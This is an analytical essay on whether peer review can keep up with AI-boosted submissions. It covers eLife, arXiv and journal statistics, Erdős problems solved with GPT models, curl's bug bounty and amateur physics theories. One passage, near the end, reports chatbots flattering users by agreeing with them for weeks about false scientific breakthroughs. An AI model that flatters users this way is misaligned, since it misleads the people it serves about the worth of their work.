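Mathematicians usually have to understand a theorem to build on it, so they have a good chance of noticing a mistake. A doctor can prescribe a drug based on a trial without testing the result, and may never find out if the trial was wrong.

Checking papers after publication can reduce the number of checks, though each one takes as much work as before. Nobody has to review a paper that nobody wants to use, and authors stop taking the same paper from journal to journal. If a paper goes to three journals and each asks three reviewers, nine people have reviewed it. But when no editor asks for reviews, a paper may get none. Heesen and Bright expect scientists to keep reading each other's work, since reviewing is already voluntary and reading helps their own research.

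### What happened to eLife

The biology journal eLife has tried a version of this. As eLife's *Scientific Publishing* explains, since 2023 it has reviewed only papers that are already on a preprint server, and it publishes every paper it reviews, with the reviews. An assessment rates the significance of the findings, from "useful" to "landmark", and the strength of the evidence, from "inadequate" to "exceptional". Authors can revise in response and decide when the paper is final.

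In October 2024, Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science database, paused its indexing of eLife. Library Learning Space (2024) reports that Clarivate cited a policy on journals where publication is "decoupled from validation by peer review". eLife then lost its impact factor, a measure of average citations that many universities use to judge researchers. Rodgers and Pattinson, two senior eLife staff members, published the journal's submission figures, shown here as monthly averages.

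| | February to December 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions a month | 508 | 533 | 238 |
| Sent to reviewers a month | 138 | 143 | 84 |
| Share sent to reviewers | 27% | 27% | 35% |

Submissions to eLife did not fall under the new model until its indexing changed. From 2024 to 2025 they fell by 18% in the UK, 40% in the US, 75% in Italy and 80% in China. Rodgers and Pattinson attribute the differences to how heavily each country's institutions rely on the impact factor. They also infer that eLife lost more weak submissions than strong ones, because the share sent to reviewers rose, but editors with fewer papers to choose from may also have become less selective.

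eLife's reviewers rated the significance of its papers much as before, most often choosing "important". That is reassuring for the journal, but nobody replicated the findings, so it doesn't show whether eLife's papers are more or less reliable than other journals' papers.

eLife's editors still decide which papers to review, and in 2025 they turned down about 65%. The psychologist Dorothy Bishop, in a comment that Wjst quotes, calls this a fatal flaw, because it still rewards hype. She suggests that editors choose papers without seeing the results. If submissions rose tenfold, eLife's editors would face the same sorting problem as any other journal's, except that the papers they turned down would already be public.

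### Finding the good papers

In *Have we already hit the peer review breaking point?*, Hahnel argues that when submissions outgrow the supply of reviewers, the obvious response is to publish first and curate later. An archive can hold the papers, but someone still has to find the good ones.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* suggests that this gets harder as fields grow. It analyses 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In fields that publish many papers a year, citations go increasingly to papers that are already famous, and new papers are less likely to gain wide attention gradually. That weakens the third premise, because volume alone can hide good work even if the share of wrong papers stays the same. It is also a problem for long-run credit. But the pattern arose in a system that mostly reviewed papers before publishing them, so it doesn't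 show that changing the order would make things worse.

Heesen and Bright worry about a runaway Matthew effect, in which famous authors get more credit than their work deserves. A newcomer's paper on an archive may get no readers, whereas a NeurIPS submission gets at least three reviewers who don't know the author's name. They respond that journal review already favours prestigious authors, and that researchers looking for an edge would have a reason to search neglected papers. They also suggest that editors could solicit reviews for every new paper, but then the demand for reviewers would again grow with the number of papers.

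Journalists, policymakers and patients may lose more. They can't judge a paper themselves, so they ask whether it has passed peer review. Heesen and Bright think passing is worth less than people suppose, since almost anything can pass review somewhere. They would prefer that journals endorse papers later, after more scientists have responded. Until then, a reporter would have no way to judge a paper. eLife's assessments partly solve this, because readers can see when reviewers found the evidence inadequate, but eLife assesses only the papers its editors choose.

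A published reply, *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, objects that Heesen and Bright ignore the cost of switching systems and the ways review before publication can avoid bias. Vazire and Levy (2026), in *Putting Journal-based Peer Review in its Place*, take a middle position. They think journals can't vet papers thoroughly, but that more transparent review could help pick out the papers that deserve closer scrutiny after publication.

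### Rejecting more papers before review

Some editors want to filter harder before publication. *Peer Review 2027* (Munger, Bakker, Berinsky and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible futures that came out of a meeting of social-science journal editors. In one, everyone may use AI, in another nobody may, and in a third only editors and reviewers may. In the fourth, authors use AI freely and people put more effort into judging the results. Scalene, a newsletter on peer review, lists this future as "Increase AI Production, Increase Human Evaluation".

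In a blog post about the paper, Munger says the group favours the fourth. He argues that a ban on authors' use of AI would be unstable because each author gains by breaking it and editors can't prove that they did, whereas they can prove plagiarism by finding a matching passage. The group thinks evaluation should earn more money and prestige, and considers submission fees as a way to slow the flow of papers.

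By December, Munger had become more impatient. *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad* (Munger 2026) describes three recent requests to review papers that he believed were largely AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose AI use, but none of the authors had fully done so, and none of the editors would act on it. He proposes that editors immediately reject such papers for poor writing, which requires no proof of AI use.

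Munger argues that rejecting some papers without review saves time for both editors and reviewers. He guesses that sending a paper through review takes an editor about 20 times as long as rejecting it at once. At that ratio, an editor who immediately rejects 80 of 100 papers spends about a quarter of the time needed to send all 100 to reviewers. Munger says he is now much less likely to review for journals that don't reject any papers this way.

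Bad prose is easy to check for, but it is weak evidence of whether a claim is right. Authors can get past the rule by editing their text or using a better model, while an amateur with a correct result and clumsy writing may be screened out. That mistake would do less harm if the paper were already on an archive, so Munger's rule would fit better with publishing first than with the system he wants to protect.

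### Incentives to publish

Another view is that both reforms treat a symptom. Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, responds to an editorial in *Learning, Media and Technology*. The journal received about 300 manuscripts a year five years ago and expects more than 2,000 this year. Belshaw objects that the editors mention the pressure to publish but aim almost all their remedies at authors. Bans and blacklists take the pressure off universities to change how they judge researchers, and publishers profit from the extra volume. Stricter disclosure rules can also backfire, because almost half of authors in a survey the editorial cites thought that disclosing AI use would count against them.

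eLife's experience supports him, since its submissions fell when publishing there became worth less to many researchers' careers. But the pressure to publish is decades older than chatbots, so it can't by itself explain why submissions have jumped recently. More likely, career incentives supply the motive and AI removes most of the effort. The explanation also fits amateurs badly, because someone with a homemade theory of the universe isn't looking for tenure.

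### Evidence that would decide between the views

The pessimists can agree with Heesen and Bright that reviewers miss most errors, but they disagree about what happens to those errors after publication. If the pessimists are right, readers are as overstretched as reviewers, and wrong claims will stay in use longer as the number of papers grows.

Researchers could start with mistakes already known. Bianchi and colleagues' human checkers judged 86 of the confirmed mistakes to be substantive. Researchers could trace the later papers that relied on the affected results and see how many of their authors noticed the problem and how long it took. The second premise would look much stronger if most noticed, and did so at least as quickly in crowded fields as in quiet ones, but weak if most copied the mistake.

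A better test would be the trial that Smith found missing. A group of journals could randomly assign half of its submissions to ordinary review and publish the other half immediately, with comments open to anyone. Two years later, specialists who didn't know which half a paper came from would check the claims that other researchers relied on. If 60% of those claims were right in the reviewed half, the trial would need about 385 checked claims in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rate of 50% in the other half.

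Running that many decisive checks would be feasible mainly in fields such as mathematics and computing. Readers in those fields also find errors most easily, so a good result there wouldn't show that publishing first is safe in medicine.

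## Has reviewing fallen behind submissions?

Nobody has run the trial that Smith wanted, which would show how much peer review adds. But archives and journals count the papers they receive, and some count the people who agree to review them. The pessimists need both figures, because verification pressure rises only if the work of checking grows faster than the capacity to do it.

### How fast submissions are growing

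arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The first doubling took eight years, and the second took about two. The most recent of those months also brought almost 9,000 support tickets for arXiv's staff and moderators, about one for every four or five papers. October's total was higher still, at 42,152, despite a new cap on each author's submissions (Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026)).

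Most of the second doubling is very recent. Achim gives arXiv's yearly totals as 248,823 in 2024 and 284,486 in 2025, a rise of 14%. If September 2025 was also 14% above September 2024, submissions rose by about 70% in the next twelve months.

Achim also collects the figures for the two large publishers in the table below. Dahl (2026), in *Is Growth Always Good News*, reports the growth at journals that use ScholarOne, a submission system he manages. The AAAI figure comes from Verma.

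| | Period | Submissions | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | September 2024 to September 2026 | 20,569 to 40,363 | 96% |
| Elsevier | 2024 to 2025 | 3.5 million to over 4.2 million | About 20% |
| Springer Nature | 2024 to 2025 | About 2.4 million (implied by its growth rate) to 3.1 million | Over 30% |
| ScholarOne journals | First quarter of 2025 to first quarter of 2026 | Not given | 33% |
| AAAI conference | 2025 to 2026 | To nearly 29,000 | Roughly 100% |

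For comparison, Achim cites an estimate that the number of published papers grew by 4% to 6% a year over much of the twentieth century.

The journal totals count a paper again each time it is submitted to another journal. If the average paper goes to 2 journals one year and 2.4 the next, submissions rise by 20% with no increase in the number of papers. Part of the growth at Elsevier and Springer Nature could therefore come from stricter editors rejecting more papers, which are then submitted elsewhere. This matters much less at arXiv, where authors normally post a paper once.

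Submissions also grew faster at small journals than at large ones. ScholarOne journals that had received fewer than 15 submissions a quarter in 2025 got 81% more in early 2026, while those that had received over 1,500 got 20% more. Dahl says this could reflect low-effort AI papers aimed at the journals least able to screen them, or researchers in growing fields finding new outlets. Some of the small journals may also have had an unusually quiet 2025, in which case their submissions would have recovered anyway.

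### Why fewer acceptances don't mean fewer reviews

The most quoted evidence of a reviewer shortage is that reviewers accepted 43% of invitations sent through ScholarOne in 2018 and 22% in 2024. Editors now need an average of 4.5 invitations to get one review, up from 2.3, according to Silverchair (2026), which owns ScholarOne.

But the number of invitations more than doubled, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). For every 100 invitations editors sent in 2018, reviewers agreed to 43 reviews. For every 200 they sent in 2024, reviewers agreed to 44. The total number of agreed reviews therefore stayed about the same or rose slightly.

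Editors also send some of the extra invitations because reviewers accept a smaller share of them. An editor who wants two reviews has to send about five invitations when 43% of people accept, and about nine when 22% do. Invitations can therefore nearly double even if editors want no more reviews than before.

Still, a flat number of agreed reviews is not good when submissions are growing. ScholarOne's pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, so the average member seems to be agreeing to about a third fewer reviews. That could mean that reviewers are tired, or that the pool now includes many people who seldom review. Refusals and unanswered invitations also slow papers down. Editors wait a combined 407 days for them per 100 invitations, according to Silverchair. That is about 18 days for each review secured, if editors send invitations one at a time.

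Some reviewing capacity may be going unused. In a 2024 survey of more than 3,000 reviewers, 30% of those in high-income countries said they got too many requests, compared with 10% in low- and middle-income countries (Holst, 2024, *Report reveals peer review capacity not used to its full potential*).

Journals had trouble finding reviewers long before chatbots. Achim cites a study of six ecology and evolution journals in which the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. In a 2016 survey, 75% of editors said finding willing reviewers was the hardest part of their job (Felisi et al., 2026). AI can't have caused those problems, though it may be making them worse. The ScholarOne acceptance rates stop in 2024, before most of the recent jump in arXiv submissions, so they don't show how reviewers have responded to it.

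Reviewing capacity can grow quickly. AAAI's submissions doubled while its reviewing committee tripled to 28,000, so the number of committee members per paper rose by about half. AAAI therefore didn't have a simple shortage of people, but the headcount doesn't measure how experienced the new members were or how long they spent on each paper.

### Editors are absorbing much of the growth

Journals can also protect reviewers through desk rejection, in which an editor turns down a paper without outside review. Between 2022 and 2025, ScholarOne's desk rejections rose by 72%, while all decisions rose by 43%. Editors made 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. These figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17%.

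Dahl doesn't say how many papers reached reviewers, but if desk rejections were 40% of all decisions in 2022, the number of papers decided after review rose by about 24%, a little over half as fast as the total.

Munger recommends this response. It means a surge in submissions needn't lead to a surge in reviews, but journals depend more on an editor's quick reading. Dahl notes that the fastest-growing small journals often rely on part-time editors and volunteers. Authors can also send a desk-rejected paper to another journal, whose editor then has to read it.

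### How much AI adds to researchers' output

Kusumegi and colleagues give the most detailed estimate of how much more a researcher writes with AI. They used preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). They left out core AI subjects, where research was growing quickly anyway.

To detect AI use, the team asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then compared how often each word appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its wording was closer to the rewrites. Authors counted as "adopters" from their first such paper onwards. The team then compared how adopters' output changed with the output of similar authors who hadn't adopted AI.

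| | Rise in output after adoption | Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions | Authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 43.0% | 23.7% |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 89.3% | Between the other two |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 88.9% | 46.2% |

The pattern suggests that AI helps most where writing in English used to take the most effort. If so, some of the extra papers report sound work that researchers had struggled to write up in English.

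Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the method, which is that the date of adoption may depend on how productive an author is. For example, suppose the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written abstracts. An author with two papers has about a 10% chance of at least one false flag, and an author with ten has about a 40% chance. A researcher is therefore more likely to be labelled an adopter during a productive year, and the comparison would credit AI with some of that productivity. Comparing each author with their own earlier output reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

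To measure quality, the team checked which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Papers with longer sentences and words were more likely to have been published if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference, including the rejected ones, showed the same reversal.

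An editor who can't tell which papers are AI-assisted sees both kinds mixed together, so the old signal weakens as the AI-assisted share grows. But the data end in mid-2024, when the models were much worse, and arXiv's monthly submissions have roughly doubled since then. Better models may have changed the size of the effect or even its direction.

### What happened at one journal

Researchers usually can't see rejected papers, but journal editors can. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by editors at the management journal *Organization Science*, analyses the journal's 6,957 first submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. It also covers 10,389 reviews, the 79% that reviewers entered as text instead of uploading as PDFs.

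They used Pangram, the detector that Emi's company sells, to give each abstract an AI score from 0% to 100%. To check that these scores reflected the whole paper, they also scored the full text of about 230 manuscripts. Papers with high-scoring abstracts generally had high scores throughout, though individual papers varied a lot.

Submissions were 42% higher from January 2024 to November 2025 than from January 2022 to November 2023. Gartenberg and colleagues describe the earlier period as before ChatGPT, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about halfway through it, so the 42% may understate the rise. The number of papers with little or no AI writing fell, so AI-assisted papers account for all of the growth. Some of them probably replaced papers that the same people would once have written without AI.

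The more heavily AI-written papers did much worse:

| AI score of abstract, papers since ChatGPT | Papers | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15% to 30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30% to 70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

Light use of AI made no clear difference, since the gap between 11.9% and 13.1% could easily be chance. The heaviest users were less than a third as likely as the lightest to be invited to revise. About 10% of the heaviest users' papers had no recorded outcome yet, compared with 3.5% of the lightest users', but leaving those papers out barely changes the difference between the two groups.

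Poor prose explains only part of this. After adjustment for readability, the date, the editor and whether all the authors worked in countries where English isn't the main language, a fully AI-written abstract was still associated with a desk-rejection rate about 19 percentage points higher. But when Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the association was no longer statistically significant. Authors who would have written weak papers anyway may use AI more, so AI may not be making papers worse. Either way, the journal has to handle more weak papers.

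Career incentives seem to matter too. The team matched 48 business schools that had responded strongly to a 2005 ranking based on publications with 48 that hadn't. After ChatGPT's release, submissions rose by about 0.1 a month more per school at the responsive schools than at the others, or roughly one extra paper every ten months. Essentially all of the difference came from papers with AI scores above 15%. The editors acknowledge that their measure of incentives is crude.

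*Organization Science* coped by expanding from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60. This kept the load on deputy editors and reviewers steady and reduced it for some senior editors, though some deputy editors still handle over 250 manuscripts a year. The editors call the system unsustainable, but according to their own figures the journal has so far kept up, using a growing amount of volunteers' time.

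### Why these figures can't show whether checking got worse

Both studies measure quality by editors' and reviewers' decisions. This is a reasonable way to test whether AI-assisted papers are weaker, provided the reviewers' standards haven't changed. It can't show whether reviewers are missing more errors, because a paper with an error that everyone missed counts as a good paper.

The studies also disagree about what good writing is. Both use the Flesch score, which rates text with shorter words and sentences as easier to read. Gartenberg and colleagues treat a low score as bad writing, and found that papers with low scores were more likely to be desk-rejected. Kusumegi and colleagues found that, among papers written without AI, a low score went with a better chance of publication. The results may differ because the studies cover different fields, but together they mean that a fall in readability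 isn't by itself evidence of worse research.

In a Cambridge University Press survey of more than 3,000 researchers, 81% agreed that the growth in research output had put peer review under pressure, and 50% linked poor-quality reviewing to the rise in submissions (Times Higher Education's *Low-quality and AI-generated papers 'could overwhelm publishing'* (2025)). Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives papers a "sheen" although "the underlying argument isn't quite there". Editors like her are well placed to notice weak papers arriving, but much less so to notice errors that get past them and their reviewers.

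### How many of the submitters are amateurs?

None of these figures shows how many submissions come from amateurs. The publishers' totals don't separate amateurs from professionals. Kusumegi and colleagues compare authors' output before and after they adopt AI, so their method reveals little about people who wrote their first paper with a chatbot. Gartenberg and colleagues found that newcomers to the field were among the most likely to use AI, but a newcomer to a management journal may be an established researcher from another field, such as economics.

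The evidence suggests that the increase in submissions comes mainly from professional researchers, but this is partly because the studies looked at professionals. The business schools that responded to rankings employ professional researchers, as do most of the institutions in Kusumegi and colleagues' data.

With little work, a publisher could estimate how many of its submissions come from amateurs by drawing a random sample of 400 and looking up whether each author has a research post, relevant training or earlier papers. If 10% of the sample came from amateurs, the true share would probably be between about 7% and 13%. The publisher could then compare how much editorial time amateurs' and professionals' papers took, and repeat the count each year. The sample would need to include desk rejections, since most amateurs' papers are probably rejected at that stage.

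### What would show that checking has become shallower

*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), in *Management Science*, names turnaround time and decision accuracy as the outcomes that suffer when AI adds to a journal's submissions. Journals routinely record turnaround time, but it is a poor measure of a review's depth, because a slow reviewer may have been careful or may have left the manuscript unopened for a month. Review length is no better a guide. At *Organization Science*, heavily AI-written reviews were about as long as human ones but focused less on the data.

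Journals could measure how accurate their reviewing is by repeating the BMJ's experiments. In the trial with 607 reviewers, the average reviewer found 2.6 of nine planted errors. Suppose a journal ran a similar test every two years, with new papers of about the same difficulty. If reviewers' scores typically varied by about two errors around the average, 400 reviewers per round would give the journal a good chance of detecting a fall from 2.6 to 2.2. The journal should let reviewers use their normal tools, because the test is meant to measure how much the whole process catches.

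A conference could also repeat the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees independently reviewed the same papers. In both 2014 and 2021, before chatbots were common, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. A much higher share now, at a similar acceptance rate, would suggest that reviewing has become less consistent, although the experiment can't detect mistakes that both committees make.

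The most direct test would be for specialists to check random samples of a journal's submissions and accepted papers every year, using the same standard. Suppose that one year 30% of submissions and 15% of accepted papers contain a serious error. Review has then multiplied the odds that a paper is sound by about 2.4. If 40% of submissions have serious errors the following year and review is equally effective, the share among accepted papers would rise to about 22%. If that share rose to 30% instead, review would also have become less effective, multiplying the odds by only about 1.6.

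## How often are amateurs' AI-assisted claims right?

How reliable a filter's output is depends on the base rate, which here is the share of submitted claims that are right. Nobody seems to have measured that share by drawing a random sample of amateurs' papers, but some organisations have come close by inviting claims from anyone and judging the ones they received.

### A prize for Fermat's Last Theorem

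Amateurs were sending experts wrong proofs long before AI. In 1908 the Göttingen Academy of Sciences announced a prize of 100,000 marks, which Paul Wolfskehl had left in his will, for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. MacTutor's *27th June* puts the prize at about a million pounds in today's money and reports thousands of attempts.

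People published more than a thousand false proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem between 1908 and 1912 alone. The first correct proof came from Andrew Wiles, a professional mathematician, in 1995. If 0.3% of attempts had been correct, a thousand attempts would have had a 95% chance of including a correct proof, so the base rate was probably lower than that. But the low rate reflects the difficulty of the problem as much as the ability of the amateurs. Ferdinand Lindemann, a mathematician famous for his work on π, published four attempts between 1901 and 1909, all of them wrong.

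Edmund Landau, who ran Göttingen's mathematics department from 1909 to 1934, had to examine the entries. Simon Singh's *Fermat's Last Theorem* describes dozens of confused proofs reaching his desk each month. Landau printed hundreds of cards with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake, and had his students fill them in.

Landau's system worked because one mistake is enough to reject a proof, and a student could usually find one. Accepting a proof took far longer. According to The Daily Telegraph's *The Wolfskehl Prize*, the Academy waited two years after Wiles finished before it paid him. The system suited a contest in which almost every entry was wrong. If one entry in ten had been right, Landau's students would regularly have found no mistake, and he would have had to read those proofs himself.

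Money wasn't the only motive. People kept submitting entries after German hyperinflation had wiped out most of the prize's value, and after Wiles collected it in 1997, one or two letters a week still arrived from people looking for a simpler proof.

### Liam Price and Erdős problem 1196

In April 2026 an amateur did succeed, with problem 1196 on the Erdős problems website, where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects the conjectures that Paul Erdős left behind. Liam Price, aged 23, had studied some mathematics at university but left before finishing. He sometimes gave ChatGPT problems from the site, including this one.

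The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which none divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. A set's score is the sum of 1/(*a* log *a*) over every number *a* in it. This example scores about 0.91, and the highest possible score is about 1.64, for the set of all primes. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in 1966 that a set containing only large numbers can't score much above 1, and that any excess approaches zero as the set's smallest number grows. The best earlier result, by Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, had lowered the proven upper limit for such sets to about 1.40.

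A commenter posted Price's prompt in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a discussion started by the user pr337h4m. Price told GPT-5.4 Pro not to search the internet, described the task as a test of its ability to find "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs", and asked for a full proof or disproof. He didn't mention that the problem was unsolved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he and his friend Kevin Barreto had found that an earlier model made little progress when it had information that a problem was unsolved.

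In 80 minutes, the model produced a proof based on random chains of numbers in which each number divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain, so the probabilities that a random chain passes through each member of the set add up to at most 1. If the chain passes through each large number *n* with a probability very close to 1/(*n* log *n*), the set's score can't be much above 1.

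The difficulty is finding a chain with those probabilities. From 12, the right chain moves down to 4 with probability 44%, and to 6 or 3 with probability 28% each. Earlier work in effect always removed the largest prime factor, so 12 always led to 4, which made the limit too high.

Price couldn't judge whether the proof was right. He sent it to Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge, who saw that it was special and alerted experts. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Lichtman said that the raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened the proof to bring out its main idea. The company Math Inc. used its own AI to turn a version of the proof into a formal one in Lean.

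*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) uses the method to settle several other conjectures. Its eight authors, who include Price, Lichtman and Tao, say that humans produced and reviewed the final proofs, starting from the AI's versions where that helped. In a 2026 blog post of the same title, Tao distinguishes between generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it, which means explaining how it fits with earlier work and where it leads. He writes that AI made generating and verifying the proofs very fast here, but digesting them still needed experts' time.

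Price's case is a poor guide to how often such attempts succeed, because people report their successes much more often than their failures. Tao made this point in the comments on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, and suggested running the same model on the problem again and reporting every result. Arb Research, a consultancy, then shared ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro in which the model was told not to search the internet. The model claimed a proof in eight of them, and several of those attempts used a neater construction than Price's. Tao concluded that the problem was quite tractable once approached the right way.

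Price's run was therefore not a fluke, but his choice of problem was lucky. An amateur who gave the same model every open problem on the site would have collected many wrong answers and needed someone like Barreto to pick out the correct ones. After the news broke, another ChatGPT user got a proof of number 1196 in 20 minutes and wrote, "I wish I was math smart to know if it worked or not."

### Right, but not new

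A correct answer to an "open" problem may not be new. In October 2025, OpenAI employees announced on X that GPT-5 had solved several Erdős problems. Tao and Bloom soon clarified that the model had only found solutions that others had already published, according to heise online's *Creative solution*.

The search was still useful, though it was an error to present its result as a new proof. Scientific American reports in another article that two mathematicians used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine problems, besides the one that prompted their search, and partial solutions to 11 more. AI tools have since helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by searching the literature.

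Barreto and Price made a similar mistake. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto posted what they believed was the first AI solution to an Erdős problem that no human had solved. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the error and said it was the second time he had made it. In January the pair solved problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

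The best count of right and wrong answers comes from Google DeepMind. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a specialised AI system on all 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. The system checked its own answers and passed 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded these, leaving out 12 that were too ambiguous to call right or wrong.

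| Result | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but for a question Erdős didn't mean to ask | 50 | 25% |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 8 | 4% |
| Correct and apparently new, in full or in part | 5 | 2.5% |

The 50 answers in the second row are valid mathematics. Some problems had lost a condition when someone copied them, and others used a technical term that the AI system misread. These errors often made the question trivial. In one case Erdős himself had misstated the problem.

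Feng and colleagues found that checking whether a solution was new, and whether it answered the intended question, took longer than checking whether it was correct. They counted as many as nine new solutions at one point, but the count fell to five as they found earlier work. Their experts thought none of the five would have justified a research paper by itself.

The people in this study were professionals, but an amateur could do something like its first stage. Someone who relied on the AI's own checks, without the experts' review, would have announced 212 solutions, of which about five were new and correct.

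In May 2026 another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems, for a few hundred dollars each. That is also about 2.5%, but it is a share of the problems attempted, not of the solutions claimed. The team used only problems already written in formal language, so a computer could reject invalid proofs before anyone saw them.

Bloom's site records the problems that people solve but not all the failed attempts, so it can't show how often amateurs are right. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that, until OpenAI's breakthrough in May 2026, most of the new results had come from hobbyists and undergraduates using public models. He also described a growing number of 100- to 200-page papers by people who had asked AI to prove a theorem, check the proof and write it up. He said no human had read these papers or was going to.

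Amateurs differ a lot in how much of their own work they can check. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service, nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics. Tao thought he had found a flaw in an argument van Doorn had worked out without AI, but van Doorn convinced him it was right. Van Doorn now uses AI for ideas, then simplifies and generalises the results himself. His claims are probably right far more often than those of an amateur who posts 200 pages without reading them.

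### curl's bug bounty

Software security has a longer record of claims from the public. curl is a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, and from 2019 its developers paid anyone who found a genuine security flaw. LWN, a news site about open-source software, reports rewards of $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one. According to CoClaw, the scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out more than $100,000.

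A report of a software flaw is a small research claim that a program will misbehave under certain conditions. Some reports come from professional security researchers, so the figures don't describe amateurs alone. But anyone could submit one, and AI made it easy to write a convincing report without understanding the code.

In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year by early July were AI "slop", and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. He also noticed more bad reports that he couldn't immediately trace to AI, so the slop doesn't account for the whole fall in the share of genuine reports.

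Three or four members of a seven-person team typically spent 30 minutes to three hours each on a report, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Since one report in 20 described a genuine vulnerability, the team spent 30 to 240 hours for each one it confirmed.

Stenberg first tried to keep the bounty and curb its misuse. He added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. The bounty closed at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying that rewards gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith".

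The reports then improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg says that slop has not been a problem since March, when curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for receiving such reports. Between 15% and 16% of reports now describe genuine vulnerabilities, the same share as before AI or slightly higher. More of the other reports identify ordinary bugs than before. But reports arrive at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate of earlier years.

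The table uses his figures. The last two columns assume that each report still takes as long to handle as it did in 2025.

| Period | Reports a week | Genuine vulnerabilities | Wrong or lesser reports a week | Hours of work a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | About 2 | About 5% | 1.9 | 3 to 24 |
| Since March 2026 | About 4 | 15% to 16% | 3.4 | 6 to 48 |

The team now confirms about one vulnerability every 11 days, compared with one every ten weeks before, and each takes about a third as much work. The total work has still doubled. A volunteer project's workload can grow even when a larger share of reports are correct, although the extra hours now go to finding real flaws.

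The rewards ended at almost the same time as AI models got better at finding real flaws, so it's unclear from the figures which change improved the reports. Ending the rewards may have driven away people who were gambling on a payout. But the number of reports kept rising without any payment, which suggests that the better models mattered. Stenberg also says that almost every report now involves AI, so AI use alone is no longer a sign that a report is bad.

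### New theories of physics

Nobody seems to have graded a sample of the physics theories that amateurs write with chatbots. The closest evidence is Ginsparg's account of rising rejections at arXiv, but it covers all kinds of new submitters, and a rejected paper isn't necessarily wrong.

These theories are harder to grade than Price's proof because they often make no claim definite enough to test. A theory that gravity comes from the flow of information, for example, would have to reproduce the fall of an apple and the orbit of Mercury, then predict something measurable that Einstein's theory gets wrong, to be useful. A chatbot can write forty pages of equations without doing any of this, and a physicist may need hours to find that out.

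The LessWrong post *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025) warns people who believe they have made such a breakthrough that many more have been fooled than have made a real one. As a first check, it suggests giving the work to a different model in a new conversation and asking for a critical assessment. This helps because the first chatbot may have spent weeks agreeing with the user.

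Price similarly gives each solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check. DeepMind's results suggest that this kind of check is useful but limited. Its system rejected 488 of its own 700 attempts, which would have saved experts a lot of reading, but more than two-thirds of the answers it passed were wrong. An author whose theory fails the check has a good reason to stop, but passing should count for much less, especially in physics, where a model may find no error because the theory is too vague.

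### Rough base rates

These figures come from different kinds of claims and different years, so they are only a rough guide.

| Kind of claim | Share right | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs of one famous theorem, before AI | Below 0.3% | Over a thousand published failures and no amateur success |
| AI answers to listed open problems in late 2025, after an AI check | 31.5% correct as written, 6.5% correct as intended, 2.5% also new | Experts graded 200 answers |
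| Security reports to curl | About 5% in 2025, 15% to 16% in 2026 | The developers judged every report, but many reporters are professionals |
| General theories of physics | Probably well below 1% | No count, only a judgement from the other rows and from how vague such theories tend to be |

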